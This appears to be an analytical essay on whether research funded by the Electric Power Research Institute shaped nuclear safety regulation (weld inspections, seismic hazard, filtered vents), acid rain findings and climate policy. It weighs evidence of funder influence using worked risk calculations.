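In 2010 Davis-Besse found cracked nozzles again, this time during an inspection that the NRC had required. The NRC thought that without the inspection, the damage could have led to a situation like the one in 2002.

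### Research that supports fewer inspections

Some of EPRI's recent research has helped reactor owners inspect less. Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* lists Constellation, a large owner of American reactors, among the winners. Constellation was the first utility to use EPRI's updated technical analysis to win NRC approval to stop inspecting certain hard-to-reach welds that run around boiling water reactor vessels.

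There is a sound engineering argument for treating welds that run around the vessel differently from those that run up and down it. In a cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t, a pressure p produces a stress of pr/t around the circumference but only pr/2t along the length. A crack in the first kind of weld can open only if the metal pulls apart lengthwise, so pressure puts half as much stress on it as on a vertical crack. The danger from a crack rises with the stress and with the square root of the crack's depth, so at half the stress the metal can tolerate a crack four times as deep, all else being equal. In practice, temperature changes and stresses left by welding complicate this, and radiation makes the steel more brittle with age.

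EPRI's analysis combines this sort of calculation with probabilistic methods, which estimate how often a vessel would fail across many possible combinations of cracks and steel properties. If failure is already extremely unlikely, another inspection can reduce the risk only slightly, but it still costs money and may expose workers to radiation. An owner could reasonably spend the same effort on a part more likely to break.

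Critics have good reason to examine such results closely. The members who pay for the research save money when it supports fewer inspections, and a committee from EPRI's own Nuclear Power Council chose the award winners. The 1993 assessments of head nozzles also relied on calculations that seemed reasonable until plants found cracks that were improbable according to those calculations. Inspections can find kinds of damage that nobody thought to include in the calculations. One compromise would be to keep inspecting a few vessels of different ages and publish the results, so that mistaken assumptions might be found.

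Faster inspections may also weaken the case for stopping them. Another of the 2025 awards went to Dominion Energy and the Swiss company Axpo for an ultrasonic method that cut the time needed to inspect reactor vessel welds from days to hours. The method may not suit the harder-to-reach welds in Constellation's reactors, but if EPRI can adapt it, skipping those inspections will save much less.

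## Risk studies beside the nuclear regulator

EPRI's argument for skipping some weld inspections depends on an estimate of how often a reactor vessel would fail. Probabilistic risk assessment applies the same idea to a whole plant, using the failure rates of its parts and operators to estimate how often accidents would happen. EPRI and the NRC both do this work, and they reached different conclusions when they studied the same risks in two areas, earthquakes and the venting of damaged reactors.

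An assessment starts with an event that could cause trouble and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails one time in 20. If the failures are unrelated, both generators fail together one time in 400. Suppose also that one time in ten the staff can't restore power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is then

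0.03 × 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.0000075 per year,

or about once in 133,000 years. Analysts add up many such sequences to get a figure for the plant.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the two generators' failures are unrelated. If a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, disables both generators one time in 100, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0125, and the frequency of core damage rises fivefold. An earthquake is especially bad because it can cut the outside power and wreck both generators at once.

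The NRC published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. EPRI reviewed it the same year, and EPRI's contractors then reworked parts of it. In *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V*, Erdmann and Kelly (1979) re-examined the system that shuts down a pressurised water reactor in an emergency. According to EPRI's summary of their work, the NRC's study had overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of about ten. They also found that some safety equipment did little to reduce the risk to the public but could greatly reduce the risk of severe damage to the plant, which matters to its owner.

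EPRI's Loewenstein and Adamantiades also wanted research spending to be roughly proportional to risk, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by its consequences. They thought that preventing accidents or detecting them early was a better investment than containing them afterwards. A filtered vent does nothing to prevent an accident, so on this view it would have to be very effective or fairly cheap to be worth buying.

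### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

Analysts assess earthquake risk by estimating how often shaking of a given strength will occur at a plant's site, then combining this with the chance that such shaking would disable the plant's equipment. If the estimated frequency is five times too high, the calculated risk is also five times too high.

Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and instruments have recorded them for only about a century. A reactor's owner needs to know about shaking that might occur once in 10,000 years, or less often. Experts therefore have to judge where earthquakes can start, how often they occur, how large they can get, and how quickly the shaking fades with distance.

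In the 1980s the NRC hired Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at eastern nuclear plants. Livermore individually questioned eleven experts on the sources of earthquakes and five on ground motion, then ran its calculations for the many combinations of their answers. Utilities paid EPRI to make its own estimate, for which it used six teams of earth scientists. The teams worked from a common database and discussed the evidence at workshops before each produced its own model. Both studies gave their experts or teams roughly equal weight, but a geologist with an unusual opinion had to persuade colleagues only in EPRI's study.

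NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accident risks at five plants, used both sets of results. For two of the plants, the analysts calculated earthquake risk twice, changing only the hazard estimate.

| Plant | Livermore, median | EPRI, median | Livermore, mean | EPRI, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, Virginia | 15 | 6.1 | 120 | 25 |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 4.4 | 0.71 | 77 | 3.1 |

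*Estimated core damage accidents caused by earthquakes, per million years of reactor operation.*

At Surry, Livermore's mean implies core damage about once in 8,300 years, and EPRI's about once in 40,000 years. At Peach Bottom, the means differ by a factor of 25. The medians are much closer, differing by a factor of about 2.5 at Surry and 6 at Peach Bottom.

The difference between medians and means helps explain what went wrong. Livermore's method let extreme opinions and very wide ranges of uncertainty pass straight into the average. Suppose four of five experts put the annual chance of strong shaking at 1 in 100,000, while the fifth puts it at 26 in 100,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 6 in 100,000, almost entirely because of one person.

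*Part A Comments Continued 62*, from a Department of Energy standard, records a reviewer's complaint that including one of Livermore's ground-motion experts, known as expert 5, raised the estimated peak acceleration by about 25 to 40 per cent. The guidelines' drafters had kept expert 5 on purpose. They expected the dispute between Livermore and EPRI to last another 18 months to two years, and thought a high estimate would make engineering assessments more stable. They judged it worse to tell a site it was safe and later change their minds than to ask for too much strengthening, and earthquake data could not have settled that judgement.

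EPRI's lower estimates suited the utilities that paid for them, so some suspicion was natural. But in 1993 Livermore asked its experts better questions, and its revised estimates were much closer to EPRI's. This suggests that the original gap came more from Livermore's methods than from any pressure by EPRI's funders. The evidence is not conclusive, because by then the experts knew about the dispute and may have been reluctant to stand out.

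### How the sponsors settled it

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly paid for a committee of seven specialists to work out how probabilistic seismic hazard studies should use experts. The committee deliberated for four years, according to the USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009). *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (NUREG/CR-6372), by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), was its report. According to the National Academies' summary, the committee concluded that serious discrepancies between earlier studies came from differences in how they had derived their inputs, even though competent specialists had done the work.

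The committee therefore concentrated on procedure. It wanted experts to evaluate every credible theory, including their rivals', instead of defending their own. Someone also had to take responsibility for combining the answers so that they represented the range of opinion among informed specialists. That person could weight the experts unequally if one would otherwise distort the result. The NRC describes four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the one before. At the simplest level, a small team reviews the literature. The more demanding levels add workshops where experts challenge one another.

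The three sponsors had an interest in ending the argument, so the report they had paid for needed an outside check. A panel of the National Research Council, which shares the nuclear regulator's initials but is separate from it, reviewed the committee's work and published its evaluation.

The same three sponsors then paid for one new model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, which they published in 2012 as NUREG-2115. Kevin Coppersmith, a member of the 1997 committee, led the technical team. The team compiled a common record of past earthquakes, heard from scientists with competing theories at workshops, and built a model that gave weight to several possible explanations. A separate panel reviewed the work throughout. The model replaced both of the 1980s source models, though analysts still have to combine it with separate estimates of how shaking fades with distance.

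This arrangement guards against funder influence at most of the points where it can affect research. The sponsors chose the question together, and outsiders could read the method and the result. The NRC kept its power to act and soon used it. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, it told American plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and eastern plants used the joint model to do so.

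But agreement is not evidence that the model is right. In the 1980s a second study exposed a weakness in Livermore's method that Livermore might not have found by itself. Any mistake in the joint model now affects both EPRI and the NRC. The US Geological Survey's separate national hazard model provides some protection, although both models probably draw on many of the same scientists and much of the same data.

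### What EPRI and the regulator may do together

EPRI and the NRC signed their first general agreement on joint research on 25 November 1997, according to the NRC's *Addendum to Memorandum of Understanding*. The 2021 renewal, the NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding*, lets them share data and costs but limits how they may use the results.

EPRI and the NRC may exchange test plans and check together that the data are sound, but they must draw conclusions from the data and decide what they mean for a rule separately. EPRI may not act as an adviser to the NRC, and it needs written permission to suggest in a publication that the NRC endorses its work. Nothing that NRC staff agree to in a joint project binds the agency when it writes rules or decides on a licence.

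The agreement also lets nine named NRC employees use MAAP, EPRI's program for simulating severe accidents. They may compare its results with those of MELCOR, the program the NRC uses, and check documents that utilities submit. This is a useful safeguard because the NRC can run MAAP itself to see which assumptions produced a result that favors the industry.

Outsiders have less access. Both sides can give final joint reports to anyone, but they normally withhold the data until the reports are final. EPRI can also ask the NRC to keep its proprietary material secret. Meetings on joint projects are generally closed if the participants will discuss such material or might reveal unverified results. The two organisations have therefore already settled a report's scope and method by the time outsiders see it, though there is a reasonable case for not publishing data that has not been fully checked.

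The line between data and conclusions is also less clear than the memorandum implies. The addendum on risk assessment commits both sides to developing "consensus guidance" on methods, and the one on earthquakes proposes mutually agreed ways to update risk estimates while "maintaining regulatory stability". The choice of method can largely determine the conclusion of a risk assessment, so two bodies that agree in advance on how to count failures will usually reach similar answers, even if they write their reports separately.

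In 2005 EPRI and the NRC's research office published a joint method, NUREG/CR-6850, for estimating the risk from fires in a plant. An analyst estimates how often a fire would start in each room, how far it would spread, which cables it would burn, and whether the remaining equipment could cool the core. The NRC had recently begun to let owners base their plants' fire protection on such estimates, so owners and inspectors both benefited from having one method. Owners who applied it often thought it exaggerated the risk. The 2021 agreement includes projects "to improve the realism" of fire assessments, and plant data may well justify that. But the NRC needs to look just as hard for places where the method underestimates the risk.

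It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement* gave its end date as 30 September 2026. The NRC's *Memoranda of Understanding* (2026), a list updated on 29 April, includes no renewal, but April would be early for one. The NRC's *Memoranda of Understanding* (2021) dates the last renewal to 28 September 2021, two days before the previous agreement ran out. A lapse wouldn't necessarily end the cooperation. An addendum on seismic risk expired at the end of 2009, and the two sides later extended it to 2016.

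### Filters after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led to a more public disagreement. Three of the damaged reactors had Mark I containments, a design that many American boiling water reactors also use. The containment is fairly small and includes a large pool of water. In an accident, steam from the reactor condenses in the pool, which also traps many radioactive particles. If cooling fails for long enough, pressure still builds, and operators have to vent gas before the containment breaks.

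Operators at Fukushima had great difficulty venting the containments. Doug True, president of the consultancy ERIN Engineering and Research, blamed slow decisions and valves that were hard to open, according to Power Magazine. He said the delay led to the hydrogen explosions. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants with Mark I or the related Mark II containments to have reliable vents. The order did not settle whether the vents should work after the core had melted, or whether they should have filters.

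EPRI's *Investigation of Strategies for Mitigating Radiological Releases in Severe Accidents*, published in September 2012, says in its abstract that there was no evidence of a long-term effect on public health from Fukushima, but acknowledges widespread contamination. In a January 2013 presentation, *Technical Analysis of Options to Prevent Land Contamination*, EPRI's chief nuclear officer, Neil Wilmshurst, said the study had "re-phrased" the question to ask which operational strategies would best prevent land contamination.

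That was a sensible question, but the NRC was considering a slightly different one, whether to require a particular piece of equipment. A study of operational strategies is more likely to favour measures operators can take with pumps and hoses they already have. EPRI probably influenced the debate more by choosing this question than through any of its calculations.

The NRC's *Initial Assessment of EPRI Technical Report* (2012) describes how EPRI used MAAP to simulate accidents in which a plant loses all its electrical power and a steam-driven pump keeps supplying water for four hours. EPRI then compared measures such as venting and spraying by how much radioactive caesium they kept inside the plant. Caesium matters because it can make land unusable for decades.

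EPRI concluded that no single measure was best in every case, but that operators had to get water onto the molten core. Otherwise the core could spread across the floor of a Mark I containment and melt through its steel wall. Radioactive gas would then escape through the hole, bypassing any filter on the vent.

The results are usually given as a decontamination factor, where a factor of 10 means that one-tenth of the caesium escapes. The NRC's *Analytical Tools used in Analyzing Severe Accident Conditions* lists a factor of 3,000 for EPRI's case with countermeasures. A run with MAAP 5.0.1 gave a factor of 10 without countermeasures and 4,656 with them. The agreement between the two results with countermeasures is only mildly reassuring, because EPRI also used MAAP.

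These factors apply only if the countermeasures work. Suppose, for illustration, that operators get water in nine times out of ten, with a factor of 3,000 when they succeed and 10 when they fail. The average share of caesium that escapes is

0.9 × 1/3,000 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.0103,

which is equivalent to a factor of about 97. If they succeed 99 times out of 100, the factor is about 750. So the operators' success rate matters far more than whether the strategy is worth 3,000 or 4,656 on paper.

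### The staff's recommendation and the Commission's answer

NRC staff reached a different conclusion in SECY-12-0157, a paper they sent to the agency's commissioners on 26 November 2012. It offered four options.

| Option | Requirement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the March 2012 order for reliable vents | No further change |
| 2 | Vents that also work during a severe accident | The Commission ordered these in 2013 |
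| 3 | Vents with engineered filters | NRC staff recommended these |
| 4 | A strategy for confining radioactive material, developed plant by plant | The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred this |

The staff's analysis was broader than EPRI's, with enclosures on MELCOR accident simulations, the consequences of a release, and the probability of different accidents. In its slides, the staff said that the combination of quantitative and qualitative factors best supported filters. It didn't claim that the numbers alone justified them. One qualitative factor was defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection in case an assumption about one of them is wrong. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*, the staff also thought that filters offered the most regulatory certainty and could be implemented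 most quickly.

A rough calculation shows why the numbers were inconclusive. The NRC estimated that a filtered vent could cost up to $15 million, while others said $30 million or more. A plant with 25 years left to run and a 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage each year has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident over that time. A $15 million filter would pay for itself only if it prevented about $30 billion of harm in that accident, and a $30 million filter only if it prevented $60 billion. An accident near a large city could plausibly cause that much harm, but many others wouldn't. If the true chance of core damage were ten times higher, the filter would be much easier to justify.

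An owners group then used EPRI's study in a tabletop exercise at a plant run by Constellation, and on 25 January 2013 the Nuclear Energy Institute wrote to Allison Macfarlane, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about filtering strategies. The commission told its staff to review both and asked them to explain why Option 4 would cover fewer kinds of accident than Option 3.

EPRI could therefore say that it had only done the research, while the industry's trade association made the case to the regulator. This separation was real, and clearer than in 1980, when NSAC itself had helped rank the NRC's proposed requirements. But EPRI's chief nuclear officer gave his own presentation on 9 January, the day the commissioners met to discuss the staff's recommendation. EPRI is very unlikely to have been surprised that its study was used to argue against the recommendation.

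In March 2013 the Commission rejected the order for filters. It chose vents that would work during a severe accident and told the staff to consider a rule on filtering strategies, with or without an external filter. The order for the new vents followed on 6 June, according to *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2017). Plants did not have to install a second vent, away from the pool, if they had a reliable strategy that made it unlikely they would need one. In practice this meant adding water, so part of the order came close to what EPRI had recommended.

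The staff kept studying filters and other measures. It analyzed accidents with a long loss of power, including those caused by earthquakes, and estimated deaths, land contamination and economic losses. It found that the risk of fatal cancer to people near the plants was already far below the NRC's safety goal, so any new measure could reduce it only slightly. In August 2015 the Commission ended the rulemaking and left the 2013 order in place.

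### The charge against the industry's analysis

Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, said after the 2013 vote that the NRC had denied the public a safety measure to save the industry money. It also rejected the idea that the Commission had merely delayed a decision, and it was right, since the Commission never required filters. According to the group, Macfarlane was the only commissioner to support the staff's recommendation.

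Pilgrim Watch, a local group in Massachusetts, called Option 4 a choice to "do nothing now" and argued that current risk assessments were inadequate for the decision. Three Mile Island Alert argued that operators might hesitate to open an unfiltered vent because they would fear the effects on people nearby. This is plausible, and if it's true, a filter also makes operators more willing to release the pressure in time, a benefit that its decontamination factor doesn't measure. A simulation that assumes operators open the vent on schedule would leave out that benefit.

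The industry replied that filters were expensive and would solve only part of the problem. RBR Consultants' *Comments on the Fukushima Accident* (2013) concluded that another filter would bring no significant health benefit beyond what Mark I plants already had, and that plants could expand the use of existing equipment much sooner. In Power Magazine's article, the lawyer Jason Zorn denied that the industry had opposed installing filtered vents at all. His denial is hard to reconcile with the general view, reported in the same article, that the decision was a victory for the industry. It is easier to accept if he meant that the industry opposed a uniform requirement and would have let each plant choose.

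Regulators in other countries often decided differently. Herranz and his coauthors list filtered vents among the upgrades that many plants had to make after Fukushima. This suggests that informed regulators could look at the same accident and reasonably want filters, but it doesn't prove that the NRC was wrong, because foreign plants have different containments and some are closer to large populations.

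The claim that EPRI's analysis led commissioners to reject the filter requirement is only partly persuasive. The study gave them a technically respectable alternative, and they asked their staff to seriously consider work based on it. But their advisory committee also preferred a plant-by-plant strategy, and staff calculations didn't clearly justify filters on cost alone. A majority might well have rejected the order without EPRI. There is also no good evidence that EPRI distorted its results. It was correct in its central point that a filter is of little use if the core melts through the containment wall, and critics rarely answered this.

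### Disagreements about data and about values

The earthquake dispute was mostly about how to make an estimate from thin data. Both sides agreed that the right answer was the actual frequency of strong shaking, and either would have changed its estimate given a much longer record. They could therefore settle the dispute by agreeing on a procedure. The only question about values was what to do in the meantime, which the drafters answered by keeping expert 5.

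Some of the filter dispute was also about facts. Engineers can measure how much caesium a filter or a pool of water removes, and they can get quotations to check whether a vent costs $15 million or $30 million. How often operators would succeed in pumping water into a damaged reactor without electrical power is also a factual question, but there have been too few severe accidents to measure it well. EPRI's simulations could show what water would achieve if it reached the reactor, and drills can show whether crews can connect the hoses. Neither provides much evidence of what would happen during a real earthquake, with high radiation and several reactors in trouble at once.

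People who agreed on all of this could still have disagreed about filters. The NRC's safety goals concern deaths, so a measure that mainly keeps farms and towns habitable does less to meet those goals. Someone who lives near a plant may care about losing a home almost as much as about a small increase in the risk of cancer. People could also disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. NRC staff thought it was a reason to add equipment, while the industry thought an owner should pay only once somebody had shown a benefit. EPRI's research can't resolve that disagreement, and a study from a utility-funded body is a poor substitute for asking the people who live downwind.

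## Disputes over EPRI's acid rain and climate research

Finding that a reactor part is cracking early costs the plant's owner money but may also save the plant, while finding that coal smoke kills fish or shortens lives costs a utility money with no benefit in return. If EPRI's funders do bias its research, the signs should therefore be easiest to find in its environmental work.

Acid rain was the first big test. According to EPRI Journal's *Acid Rain Research* (1983), utilities produced about two-thirds of the man-made sulphur emissions in the industrial north-east. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report says acid-rain curb will raise electric bills 50%* (1983) describes a survey in which half of the 24 eastern utilities expected emission controls to raise rates by more than 14 per cent in the first year. The industry warned of increases of up to 50 per cent in some places.

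### Where the sulphur went

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which reacts in the air to form sulphates and then sulphuric acid. A lower pH means more acid, and each whole step on the scale is a factor of ten. Carbon dioxide alone gives rain a pH of about 5.6, and other natural substances can lower it to between 4.5 and 5. Rain in the north-eastern United States had a pH between 4.0 and 4.5. Rain at 4.3 is about 20 times as acidic as rain at 5.6.

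EPRI's Sulfate Regional Experiment, completed in 1981, traced where sulphates came from and how they travelled. It combined readings from 54 ground stations and five aircraft, according to EPRI Journal. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences credited it with producing the best data then available on the region's air quality.

The same panel found "no evidence for strong nonlinearity" between sulphur emissions and the sulphate that reached the ground, so halving emissions east of the Mississippi would nearly halve the deposits across that area. This was bad news for the owners of old coal plants, and EPRI Journal reported it prominently. The magazine added that nobody could say whether cuts in the Midwest would help the Adirondack Mountains. That was true, since an average over half a continent doesn't show where the benefit falls, but legislators didn't need that information if their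 goal was to reduce acid rain overall.

### Three lakes under the same rain

In 1977 EPRI began to study Woods, Sagamore and Panther, three neighbouring lakes in the Adirondacks. The lakes received similar amounts of acid and lay on the same kind of granite, but Woods was highly acidic, Sagamore slightly acidic and Panther roughly neutral. Over five years, researchers took about half a million measurements of the air, trees, snow, soil, streams and lakes.

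The researchers found that most of the neutralising happened in deep soil. Where the soil was thin or the ground steep, rain reached the lake before the soil could neutralise much of the acid. Snow stored acid all winter and released it quickly in spring. The University of Virginia's report for the project, *Integrated lake-watershed acidification study. Volume 3. Lake chemistry program. Final report*, traces the difference between the lakes to how much calcium, magnesium and similar material the surrounding land released.

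Land can explain why some lakes are more acidic than others even when the acid comes from rain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rain brings 10 units of acid to each lake's surroundings, and that the land can neutralise 15 units at Panther, 9 at Sagamore and 4 at Woods. No acid reaches Panther, 1 unit reaches Sagamore and 6 reach Woods. The differences between the lakes come entirely from the land, but if the rain brought only 4 units, no acid would reach any of them.

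All three lakes had the same rain, so comparing them couldn't show what cleaner rain would do. EPRI built a computer model to estimate that. *Regional Integrated Lake-Watershed Acidification Study (RILWAS)* reports that two engineering firms and several universities later tested the underlying theory at 24 Adirondack lakes.

### What EPRI made of the evidence

Ralph Perhac, who directed EPRI's environmental assessment work, testified at a House hearing on acid rain in February 1980 (listed in Rothschild, *Online bibliography*). Perhac held that something other than precipitation had made the lakes acidic. The journalist Robert Boyle, who disagreed, pointed out that the three lakes differed in their capacity to neutralise acid. Both men were describing the same fact. Perhac was right if he meant that the land explained why one lake was worse than another, but that did not rule out rain as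 a cause of the acidity at Woods Lake.

Most scientists were more willing than EPRI to attribute the acidification of lakes to acid rain. GAO's *The Debate Over Acid Precipitation* (1981) found "substantial consensus", though not unanimity, that acid precipitation was the main reason some lakes were becoming more acidic. In 1983, EPRI's magazine said that some Adirondack lakes had become too acidic for sport fish, but that "what we do not know is how they got that way".

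Among 217 high-altitude Adirondack lakes, 4 per cent had a pH below 5 in the 1930s and 51 per cent did in 1975. A newer survey of 2,273 lakes put the share at only 4.7 per cent. The magazine presented these as data that could lead to different conclusions about the trend, but the newer survey measured a much larger group of lakes only once, so it couldn't show a trend. The magazine's stronger objection was that older tests tended to make water look less acidic than it was, which would have exaggerated the change.

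It also suggested that some lakes might never have supported fish. But Bill Marleau, a local forest ranger, told Sports Illustrated in *When it rains* (1982) that Woods Lake was his old fishing hole and that the fish had gone. His account doesn't prove that acid killed them, but it makes it unlikely that the lake never had fish.

Others in this debate were much worse offenders than EPRI. GAO complained of misleading statements on both sides and quoted a salmon conservation group that said 48,000 North American lakes were "doomed to destruction". EPRI's scientists mostly made accurate statements about what remained uncertain, but such statements could decide the policy.

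EPRI had paid a consultancy to develop ADEPT, a computer model that weighs the cost of controls against the chance that they will work. Suppose controls cost $4 billion a year and would prevent $6 billion of damage, but only if power plants are the cause. The controls are worth their cost only if the chance that power plants are the cause is above two-thirds. At 80 per cent, the expected gain is $800 million a year. At 50 per cent, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and it makes sense to wait for more research. An adviser who persuades Congress that the chance is only 50 per cent can therefore stop the controls without changing any of the measurements.

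Others used EPRI's findings more freely. In *Acid Rain*, a 1980 episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the coal executive William Poundstone questioned whether cutting sulphur emissions would help, mentioning that "EPRI tells me" rain in Samoa was also highly acidic. Natural sources can make rain acidic in remote places, but Samoa is poor evidence about New York, where man-made sulphur far outweighed natural sulphur.

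In an editorial in the 1983 issue, EPRI senior vice president Richard Balzhiser argued that new clean-coal technology could do more good in the long run than "costly retrofitting" of existing boilers. He also called adding lime to lakes the only certain way to restore them, with or without controls on power plants. An article in the same issue said that EPRI's charter was to provide scientific information, which couldn't determine policy by itself. Balzhiser's views were reasonable enough for an engineer to offer, but they amounted to policy advice that suited EPRI's members.

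### What happened when emissions fell

Later federal research partly supported each side. *Acid Rain*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, reports that a ten-year federal programme found damage ranging from negligible for crops to modest for some lakes and streams. This was much less than campaigners had claimed in their more alarming statements. But Lawrence Baker of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues analysed federal data on 1,180 lakes and 4,670 streams and found that acid rain was most likely to have affected lakes in the Adirondacks (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

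The three lakes received the same rain, so comparing them could not show what would happen if the rain became less acidic. The Clean Air Act of 1990 allowed that test by requiring utilities and other industries to cut sulphur dioxide emissions roughly in half. Researchers led by Charles Driscoll of Syracuse University later found a broad fall in acidity across the Adirondack lakes, which they attributed to federal limits on sulphur dioxide. EPRI has also acknowledged evidence of recovery there.

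The recovery undermines Balzhiser's claim about lime. He had a point about speed, because Driscoll's team expected full recovery to take several more decades unless acid rain decreased further. But waiting for researchers to settle every question would have delayed even this improvement.

### The Six Cities Study

In 1976, EPRI also joined the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences in sponsoring a Harvard School of Public Health study of air pollution and health. It became one of the most damaging studies of the pollution EPRI's members produced. Countway Library's *Center Receives Harvard Six Cities Study Research Data* lists the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as another sponsor.

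Pollution levels differed greatly among the six communities, which ranged from the industrial town of Steubenville, Ohio, to Portage, Wisconsin. According to Monforton (2012), the researchers recruited 8,111 randomly selected residents between 1974 and 1977, tested their lungs and asked about their health and work. Each year they sent every participant a postcard to ask whether the named person had died (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years*, 2024). They also measured the air in each city.

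This design has a large advantage over comparing official death rates. More smokers or older residents could raise an industrial town's death rate even if its air did no harm. The Harvard team knew each person's age, diet, occupation and smoking history, and could allow for them. In 1993 they reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the adjusted death rate was 26 per cent higher in Steubenville, the most polluted city, than in Portage, the least polluted.

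Six cities is a small number, and some unmeasured difference between them might have explained part of the gap. A later Harvard study using newer statistical methods reached the same main conclusion.

The 1993 result mattered to utilities because it concerned fine particles, which include sulphates from power plants. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *A giant step towards cleaner air*, the study paved the way for the first federal limits on particles smaller than 2.5 microns. The EPA adopted these in 1997, after the American Lung Association sued over the existing standards. States then had to bring polluted areas within the limits, and power plants were an obvious place to seek reductions. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* says the findings were costly for operators of fossil-fuel plants. It is hard to say how much of that cost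 to attribute to this study, since the EPA had other research to consider.

Industry critics attacked the work as "secret science" because the researchers kept participants' health records confidential. Outsiders make a similar complaint about EPRI's proprietary data, but having promised 8,111 people privacy is a much better reason to withhold data than charging a fee for it.

EPRI deserves credit for the study, but how much depends partly on when it paid. It committed its money in 1976, before anyone knew what the study would find. It is unclear when its payments ended, but Countway Library describes the project as running from 1975 to 1988, so EPRI may have stopped paying before the team published its analysis of deaths. The study had two federal sponsors and a university ran it, so utilities that disliked the result would have had little chance of suppressing it.

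EPRI financed another unwelcome health finding. Buderi's *Industry-Supported Labs Battle To Gain Respect* describes research that found sulphur dioxide from power plants could make asthma worse.

### EPRI in the record of climate denial

EPRI's early climate work is also better than its reputation. *Utilities Knew* (2021), a highly critical report by the advocacy group Energy and Policy Institute, concedes that EPRI and the Edison Electric Institute (EEI) sponsored "cutting-edge climate research" in the 1970s and early 1980s. From 1982, EPRI supported Charles Keeling, who had kept the best-known record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Grist's *America's electric utilities spent decades spreading climate misinformation* quotes a 1977 EPRI article that said burning fossil fuels would be "essentially unacceptable" if climate change became a major concern.

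For *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial* (2022), Emily Williams and three colleagues analysed 188 documents from 1968 to 2019, including speeches, memos, articles and advertisements from utilities, trade associations and front groups. The documents included a representative sample of the journals that EEI and EPRI published. UC Santa Barbara's *Denial, Doubt and Delay* summarises the results by decade.

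| Period | What Williams and her colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | Utilities received and issued early warnings about fossil fuels |
| 1980s | They stressed uncertainty and promoted doubt |
| 1990s | They moved towards outright denial and helped found front groups |
| From 2000 | They argued for delay, pointing to other countries and sectors and to "clean coal" |

These findings describe utility organisations as a group, and EPRI's own role is much harder to determine. Meyer reports in *It Wasn't Just Oil Companies Spreading Climate Denial* that EEI and three utilities helped to set up the Global Climate Coalition, which attacked climate scientists and opposed emission cuts. EEI also helped start a group whose advertisements asked, "Who told you the earth was warming, Chicken Little?" EPRI's reported connection is that one of its employees took part in the coalition's meetings.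 A more serious criticism of EPRI is that, according to Meyer, it and EEI did not consistently acknowledge climate change and the need for policy in their documents until 2015.

In 1986, when utilities as a group were supposedly promoting doubt, an EPRI article said the build-up of greenhouse gases might turn out to be "the greatest environmental problem of modern times". Around 1990, EPRI's environment division planned to lead the industry's response to climate change. Nils Randlev Hundebøl and Kristian Nielsen describe this in a 2015 article in History and Technology, which Aarhus University's *Artikel i History and Technology* introduces. In their account, EPRI gradually learned that natural science alone was an inadequate response to environmental and social change.

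EPRI turned increasingly to models that combined climate science with economics. Richard Richels, who helped develop one of them, was a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change from its 1995 assessment onwards. Meyer's statement that EPRI and the rest of the industry united against "any effort to understand or stop" climate change is therefore too strong, at least about efforts to understand it.

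The two histories are compatible because EPRI could pay for sound research while encouraging its readers to wait. The cover note of EPRI Journal (1995) called solid science and economic analysis "prerequisites" for cost-effective climate policy. Few people would object to either, but the panel had already said in 1990 that immediate reductions were needed. Making analysis a prerequisite delays policy for as long as the analysis remains unfinished.

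According to Meyer, neither EPRI nor EEI denied the 2022 study's findings. EPRI's spokesperson, Rachel Gantz, responded that the institute "examines all risks to the grid, including climate", which doesn't address what it published in the 1990s. A fairer test of EPRI would count its documents separately from EEI's and compare them, year by year, with what climate scientists were saying.

### The dispute over SMARTargets

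In July 2025 EPRI released a draft method, called SMARTargets, to help utilities set climate targets. The Energy and Policy Institute objected that utilities could use it instead of methods from independent bodies such as the Science Based Targets initiative, and then scale back their commitments. The draft rests on six "key scientific observations" about the limits of climate science and the many possible ways to hold down warming. Steven Clarke of Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, called the draft "a step backward".

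The advocacy group also complained that EPRI had not disclosed its utility funding when it released the draft, had picked the scientific reviewers itself, and had not published their comments. These procedural complaints are easier to check than the group's prediction of what utilities will do.

EPRI answered that it had followed a rigorous process, with "significant scientific, utility, and stakeholder input and review", which confirms that utilities helped shape a method for judging utilities. It did not directly answer the question about disclosure. EPRI had published the reviewers' comments by 8 August, 30 days into the 45-day public comment period. That left the public about two weeks to check whether EPRI had followed the reviewers' advice and to respond.

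The complaint about disclosure is fair but minor. EPRI's accounts are public, and a state regulator would know who funds EPRI, though an investor reading the draft might not. Organizations often choose their own reviewers, and these reviewers may have been excellent. But EPRI has used a stronger form of review before. When it and two federal agencies paid for the committee on earthquake hazards, a separate National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's work.

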